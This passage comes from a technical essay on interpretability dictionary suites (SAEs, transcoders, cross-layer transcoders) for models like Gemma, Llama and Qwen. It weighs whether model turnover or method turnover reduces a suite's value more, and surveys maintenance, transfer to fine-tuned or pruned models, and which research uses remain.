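Other findings have been repeated on the same model, which is a cleaner test. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features in three published transcoders that correspond to these neurons, and removing their contributions lowered the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Dunefsky and colleagues likewise used transcoders to revisit how GPT-2 small picks a later year, which other researchers had already explained without them.

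A third case concerns how models predict line breaks. Anthropic had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular positions in a line. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear examples in a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them closely followed a single neuron.

However, agreement between transcoders and neurons is weaker evidence than it seems. If a transcoder feature is a copy of a neuron, finding both in a circuit confirms that the unit matters but doesn't give independent support for the explanation.

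Some findings don't carry over. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer respond, but each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features at the same place combine a few neurons into a unit specific to "red". A researcher who starts from neurons would find no single unit for "red", though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such features. More detailed accounts of a mechanism can also fail to carry over. In the "Copenhagen" case, per-layer transcoders showed features strengthening one another, but the CLT did not.

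### Keeping old suites usable

Shared tools make a change of method easier because users don't have to learn a new system for each kind of dictionary. In SAELens, the call that loads a 2024 Gemma Scope SAE also loads a newer Matryoshka SAE for the same model. For a dictionary from another library, someone has to write a custom loader. SAEs in SAELens are ordinary PyTorch modules, so people can use them with other frameworks if they can extract the right activations.

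Neuronpedia has added new methods while keeping its older SAE material. According to its blog, it introduced attribution graphs in June 2025, natural language autoencoders in May 2026 and the Jacobian lens in July 2026. In June 2026 it also added pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Its *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists where one Gemma Scope SAE attaches to the model, its architecture, its training data and its SAEBench scores. The weights would be almost useless to a newcomer without the attachment point and the architecture.

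The software that loads these suites needs maintenance. Version 6 of SAELens changed what the loading call returns. Its developers kept the old form working, with a warning, which helps because the instructions on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page still use it. They also removed many old training options, since the best ways to train SAEs had changed quickly. People can still load an old SAE, but they may need an old version of the library to train another one the same way. In September 2025 the developers fixed a mistake in how SAELens converted its own earlier TopK SAEs.

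Decode Research runs both SAELens and Neuronpedia, so much of the field depends on its funding and attention. It reduced that risk in March 2025 by releasing Neuronpedia's code and 4 terabytes of data (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Others can now host the old feature pages at their own expense.

Maintenance can improve an old suite. In June 2025 Neuronpedia introduced a labeling method that also uses the output tokens a feature promotes. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that the method is better at recognizing features that make the model say a particular word. Anyone can apply it to features from 2024 without retraining anything.

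### Ways to lose less

The simplest precaution is to train fewer dictionaries. Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and covered only one layer of each. Google compromised with Gemma Scope 2, which has many SAE sizes at four depths and fewer sizes at every layer. Google recommends the four-layer set to anyone who isn't tracing whole circuits. A small suite takes less compute to replace, but its users can't follow a computation from layer to layer, and the concept they want may be clearer in a layer the suite doesn't cover.

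Spending less on training each dictionary also puts less money at risk. But shorter training lowers the agreement between seeds, which makes the labels and findings harder to carry over. Narrower dictionaries cost less and agree better across seeds, but they miss features such as "make sure".

Saving activations lets a group try a new method without running the model again. The activations for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes, so few groups can keep them for long. Saved activations also help only with methods that use those sites, and an attribution method that needs gradients still has to run the model. Recomputing activations during training avoids storing them but slows every additional run.

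A group could also design its dictionaries to be easier to replace. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one.

Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder from the model's own neurons instead of at random. After training, 92% of the features still pointed fairly closely along a neuron's input direction, compared with 11% after random initialization. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner. A later method can use the neurons as a fixed reference for these features, but this approach assumes that neurons are a good place to start. If the model spreads an important concept over many neurons, this transcoder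 may be less likely to find it.

Developers can write tools that don't assume one type of dictionary. This takes extra work at the start, and a general interface may hide differences that matter, such as a transcoder's separate input and output sites. Researchers can also publish the prompts, interventions and expected changes in output for their findings, not just a list of feature numbers. The write-up takes longer, but someone with a different dictionary can then run the same test.

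## Model turnover and method turnover compared

A finding such as the "Texas" step can still hold after the method changes, but a suite's weights can't be reused on a separately trained model. This difference alone doesn't show which kind of change reduces a suite's value more, because models and methods change at different rates and people often keep using old models. The table gives dates for five suites, where "next method" means the first prominent new way of decomposing or reading activations released after the suite.

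| Suite | Model released | Suite released | Next model | Next method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small SAEs (Bloom) | 2019 | February 2024 | 2020 (GPT-3) | June 2024 (transcoders) |
| Gemma Scope | June 2024 | July 2024 | March 2025 (Gemma 3) | March 2025 (CLTs) |
| Llama Scope | July 2024 | October 2024 | April 2025 (Llama 4) | March 2025 (CLTs) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 (Gemma 4) | May 2026 (NLAs) |
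| Qwen-Scope | 2025 (Qwen3), by April 2026 (Qwen3.5) | April 2026 | 2026 (Qwen3.8) | May 2026 (NLAs) |

Gemma 3, the first papers on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and Google DeepMind's decision to do less SAE research all date from March 2025. Google DeepMind (2024) had announced Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024, so the suite was about eight months old. We can't tell from the dates alone whether someone who stopped using it that spring wanted the newer model, wanted attribution graphs or had lost confidence in SAEs.

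The GPT-2 SAEs are more informative. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-3 about four years before Joseph Bloom trained them, so model turnover can't have ended their usefulness. Their users chose an old model because it is small, familiar and needs little compute.

The two Gemma suites show how much a delay in training can shorten the time a suite is current. Doolpa's *Google Releases Gemma 4* (2026) dates Gemma 2 to June 2024 and Gemma 3 to March 2025. The first suite came out about a month after Gemma 2, but the second, Gemma Scope 2, came out nine months after Gemma 3. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) introduced Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, so Gemma Scope 2 covered Google's newest open models for only three and a half months. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) followed five weeks later.

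### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained more than a trillion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, list these parts:

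| Type of dictionary | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on attention output, MLP output and residual stream | Every layer | 16K and 262K |
| Transcoders, with and without skip connections | Every layer | 16K and 262K |
| The same types, with more choice of size and sparsity | Four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth | 16K to 262K; up to 1M for residual-stream SAEs |
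| Crosscoders | The same four layers, combined | 66K to 1M |
| CLTs (270M and 1B models only) | All layers, combined | 262K and 524K |

The sets for every layer come in two levels of sparsity, so each layer has 12 SAEs and eight transcoders. The five sizes of Gemma 3 have 188 layers in total, or 376 counting both versions, so these sets alone contain about 7,500 dictionaries. Neuronpedia has pages for more than 64 million of their features.

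CLTs are missing for the larger models because they grow so quickly with depth. Each layer needs a decoder to itself and to every later layer, which makes 351 decoders for the 26-layer 1B model and 1,953 for the 62-layer 27B model. A set of per-layer transcoders for the 27B model needs only 62. McDougall and colleagues kept the computation manageable with code that skips inactive features, but they still had to split the decoder weights across many devices.

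They also saved work by starting each CLT or crosscoder from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained. They went through the layers in order and took the first features from each dictionary, because Matryoshka training makes those the most general. For each feature they took, they marked the most similar one in each later layer to avoid picking the same concept twice. In the crosscoder they tracked, the features stayed fairly close to their starting directions throughout training. Old weights can therefore remain useful after a change of method, at least for the same model and the same places inside it.

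The training also changed in smaller ways. To get SAEs with a chosen number of active features $L^*$, the team used the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. With a target of 50, an activation that uses 60 features costs $4\lambda$, one that uses 100 costs $100\lambda$, and one that uses only 40 also costs $4\lambda$. A second penalty eliminated features that were active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, the team fine-tuned the base SAEs on the models' own answers to prompts from real users. The 2024 chat SAEs had seen only pretraining text.

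Which dictionary to use depends on the task. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs for finding features connected to a behavior, for example to steer the model, and transcoders with skip connections for tracing circuits. McDougall and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" in the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. CLTs needed fewer features than per-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the output, as Anthropic had found. But studying the three larger models requires per-layer transcoders.

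The release doesn't mean the team had changed its mind about SAEs. The announcement repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority, and McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE architectures. Their list of open problems still includes finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

### Suites that changed only one thing

Gemma Scope 2 changed the model and the method together, so it can't separate their effects. Other releases come closer to doing so.

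The Qwen team at Alibaba chose an older method for newer models, although transcoders and CLTs were already available. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with TopK SAEs, the design that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, and uses their remedy for dead features. Its 544 SAEs cover the residual stream at every layer and have 32K to 128K features each. The team applied them to its own development work. In one case, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, so the team ranked the active features by strength, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it to get an English answer. The team also used SAE features to discourage such mixing during fine-tuning and to produce examples of endless repetition for reinforcement learning.

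*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* already provides TopK SAEs for all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model. Each was trained on 110 million tokens of code, about a seventieth of what most Gemma Scope SAEs received. They were meant only for selecting features to help train a small model that drafts text for the large one. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a Matryoshka SAE with 131K features for one layer of the 31B Gemma 4 model.

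Researchers have also applied newer methods to older models, as with the Matryoshka SAEs and the CLT for Gemma 2 2B. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduced another new kind of SAE, trained on two layers of the same model with only about 29 million tokens. These releases are much smaller than Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope, and some exist mainly to test a method.

New models therefore seem to be what prompts people to train large suites. This evidence covers only the people who train suites, though, and users may have other reasons to stop using an old one.

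### Old dictionaries on altered models

Many new models are modified versions of old ones, and dictionaries trained on the old model often still work on the new one. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) relies on a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on a base model usually transfer to its chat version. In the middle layer of Mistral 7B's chat version, replacing the activations with a base SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for an SAE trained on the chat version. The base SAE also explained less of the variance (61% compared with 69%) and used more features.

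Those figures exclude tokens with unusually large activations, often the first token of a text. These made up fewer than 1% of tokens, but the base SAE reconstructed them very badly. Fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens largely fixed this, compared with the 800 million used in the original training. The first-generation Gemma 2B was an exception, as its base SAEs failed on the chat version, whose weights were unusually different from the base model's.

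*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found a similar split with models fine-tuned for particular subjects. SAEs for Mistral 7B worked reasonably well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, while those for Gemma 2B did much worse on a version fine-tuned for coding. With only two pairs of models, we can't tell whether the subject or the model caused the difference.

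How well SAEs transfer between versions of a model can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base version did almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

Dictionaries can even remain usable after developers remove many of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a Gemma Scope 2 SAE to Gemma 3 1B after removing half of its weights. With Wanda, a pruning method that takes activations into account, the share of variance the SAE failed to explain rose only from 0.011 to 0.024. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 0.077 and reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

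These tests mostly measure reconstruction or average loss, so they don't show that all the labels are still right. The losses on unfamiliar prompts in Google DeepMind's probing tests are a reason to be careful about assuming they are.

Separately trained models need a translation between their activations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moves SAEs between models of different sizes in the Pythia, Gemma and GPT-2 families. The general idea is to learn one affine map (a matrix and an offset) from the new model's residual stream to the old one's, and another map back. If $Q$ and $q$ translate into the old model's coordinates, and $P$ and $p$ translate back, the old SAE can reconstruct the new model's activation $x$ as

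$$\hat{x} = P\,\mathrm{SAE}(Qx + q) + p$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, rotating the stream turned (2, 0.5) into (−0.5, 2), which activated the SAE's "baseball" feature instead of "cats". Using $Q$ to rotate the activation back before passing it to the SAE restores "cats" to 1.8. Real models don't differ by an exact rotation, so some error remains, but *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* reports that starting from a smaller model's SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. The paired models come from the same family, so a map from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 might work less well.

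Labeling tools show a similar difference between changing dictionaries and changing models. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe SAE features from their directions. This labeler could describe features from other dictionaries for the same model without changes, but it needed an adapter to translate between the two sets of activations when the features came from smaller models.

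### Who still uses the older suites

SAE research continued after March 2025. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies up to October 12, 2026. Their counts add up to 1 study from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. They warn against reading these figures as a growth curve, because they selected the studies and dated each by the version they cite rather than when it first appeared. Two papers from November 2026, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), show that work on both SAEs and transcoders was continuing.

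The older suites still have users. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026) studied seven models, using Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma Scope 2 for three sizes of Gemma 3. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to test the tools "practitioners actually use", with Llama Scope as a check on a different model family.

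Neither paper used the original Gemma Scope. Llama 4 had been out for more than a year, but researchers who wanted SAEs for a Llama model still used the 2024 suite. Those who wanted them for a Gemma model used the newer Gemma suite. In these cases, researchers seem to have switched suites when a comparable one for a newer model came out, not as soon as the model itself did. Two papers are a small sample, and the original Gemma Scope still has users. *When Safety Speaks a Language*, from August 2026, applied that suite's base SAEs to all 42 layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

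For its circuit analysis, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the per-layer transcoders that Hanna and colleagues had published for Qwen3 in 2025. Each has about 164,000 features. Cross-layer transcoders had been around for more than a year by then, but they hadn't made the simpler per-layer ones obsolete.

Anthropic, which also has CLTs and NLAs, still uses SAEs to study worrying behavior in transcripts. An ordinary SAE lists features separately for every token, so a 500-token answer with 50 active features per token produces 25,000 activations to look through. The turn-averaged SAE that Der, Kamath and Thompson presented in June 2026 reconstructs the average activation over the whole answer, so it would list only 50. They trained it on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is another case of a newer method being used on an older model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right turn out of ten 74% of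 the time with the turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time.

### A simple calculation

Suppose new models arrive at a rate $m$ and each removes a share $s_m$ of the value a suite has left. New methods arrive at a rate $d$ and each removes a share $s_d$. Method turnover then accounts for this fraction of the loss:

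$$\frac{d\,s_d}{d\,s_d + m\,s_m}$$

Google released three new generations of Gemma in the 26 months after the first, or about one every nine months. New methods are harder to count. RSS Parrot, which relays Anthropic's research feed, lists the first large SAE study in October 2023, the CLT papers in March 2025 and NLAs in May 2026, with gaps of about 18 and 13 months between them. The table uses one new method every 18 months.

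The last column is based on new suites rather than new models, since an old suite may keep its users until someone trains a comparable one for a newer model. The assumed interval between suites is 18 months, because Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 came out almost 17 months apart.

| Value lost with each new model or suite | Value lost with each new method | Due to methods, new model every 9 months | Due to methods, new suite every 18 months |
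|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 80% |

When a new model arrives every nine months, a new method has to remove twice as much of a suite's value as a new model does to account for half of the loss. If each new model removes more than half of the suite's value, method turnover can't be the larger cause, because each new method would have to remove more than 100%. But if the suite loses value only when a successor suite appears, the two kinds of change arrive equally often, and the one that removes more value each time accounts for more of the loss.

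Counting transcoders and the Jacobian lens as separate methods would raise $d$. This might not change the result much, because a small change of method probably removes a smaller share of a suite's value.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, that every change of the same kind does the same damage, and that nothing else reduces a suite's value, so it leaves out reappraisal. It also assumes that a new method can only reduce a suite's value. But attribution graphs made Gemma Scope's transcoders more useful, so $s_d$ was negative for that part of the suite in 2025.

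When both changes come at once, knowing how much value each would remove alone isn't enough to divide the loss between them. Suppose Gemma 3 alone would have removed 60% of Gemma Scope's value, and CLTs alone 40%. Together they leave 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, a loss of 76%. If we count the model first, it accounts for 60 points and the method for the other 16, or 21% of the loss. If we count the method first, the method accounts for 40 points, or 53% of the loss. There is no good reason to choose either order for two changes in the same month.

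### The case for each cause

Model turnover affects every tool at once, because a separately trained model needs new SAEs, transcoders, NLAs and neuron descriptions. Method turnover is less disruptive, since someone who stays with the same model can keep some labels, stored activations and even weights. Safety researchers may also have no alternative to changing models. The first advantage Google DeepMind lists for Gemma Scope 2 is that a more advanced model should allow people to study more complex behavior. The strongest evidence that model turnover matters more is that the team trained thousands more SAEs for a newer model after publicly lowering its opinion of them. The Qwen team likewise chose a two-year-old design for its new models.

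People can keep studying a model after it has been replaced. They still study GPT-2 small after seven years, and they can use its SAEs to answer any question about it that those SAEs could help answer in 2024. Retraining is also getting cheaper, because researchers can do shorter runs for narrow purposes or start from another model's SAE. As long as people trust the method, a new model creates demand for another suite of the same kind. A better method could end that demand and also affect every suite in use, whereas the release of Gemma 4 is no reason to stop using Llama Scope on Llama 3.1.

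So far, though, new methods have mostly supplemented older ones. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders and CLTs alongside its SAEs, and Anthropic still uses SAEs after publishing NLAs. The argument for method turnover therefore depends partly on a decline in older methods that hasn't happened yet, and the argument for model turnover depends heavily on what a few well-funded teams chose to train. We can't tell from either argument how much value a typical user lost.

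### What ends each use

The answer also depends on what people do with a suite.

| Use | Effect of a new model | Effect of a new method | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Users need new dictionaries | SAEs on MLP outputs become much less useful | Method for SAEs, model for transcoders |
| Steering | Users need new dictionaries | Small so far | Reappraisal, then model |
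| Data debugging | Small | Another tool may be more convenient | Probably method |
| Teaching | Examples become dated | Teachers have to rewrite lessons | A successor suite |
| Serving as a baseline | Small while people still test on the old model | The suite may become more useful | Model, slowly |

Circuit tracing is the clearest case of method turnover. After March 2025, people who stayed with Gemma 2 still had a reason to replace its SAEs, because attribution graphs need dictionaries that approximate MLP layers. They could use the suite's transcoders or the new CLT instead. But people who wanted to trace circuits in Gemma 3 needed newly trained transcoders, whether per-layer or cross-layer.

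**Steering** with SAE features lost value mainly because it compared poorly with simpler methods. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B toward a chosen language. Adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE itself may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers to try such direct methods before turning to a dictionary. Researchers who still prefer SAE features, perhaps because they want to see what they are changing, need a dictionary for the model they want to steer.

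Smith and colleagues pointed out that data debugging hardly depends on the model's age. A new method could make Gemma Scope less attractive for it by finding the same faults with less effort. The turn-averaged SAE shows how that might happen with long transcripts, where token-level features become too numerous to handle easily. An old model could also miss faults in material it handles poorly, such as text in a language it can barely process.

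For teaching, the successor suite seems to matter most. Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would switch its exercises from the 2024 suite to Gemma Scope 2. However, on its *Gemma Scope 2* page, Neuronpedia directs newcomers to the original Gemma Scope demonstration first, because the original has more material for beginners. A good explanation of how a feature works doesn't need the latest model, and new explanations take time to write.

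Method turnover can make an old suite more useful as a baseline, since inventors of a new method need something to compare it with. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs and OpenAI's TopK SAEs for the same model as "teachers" for a new design. Such work needs a well-known published dictionary, and the age of the model hardly matters. The suite stops being useful as a baseline only when researchers stop testing methods on that model, because a fair comparison requires applying both dictionaries to the same activations.
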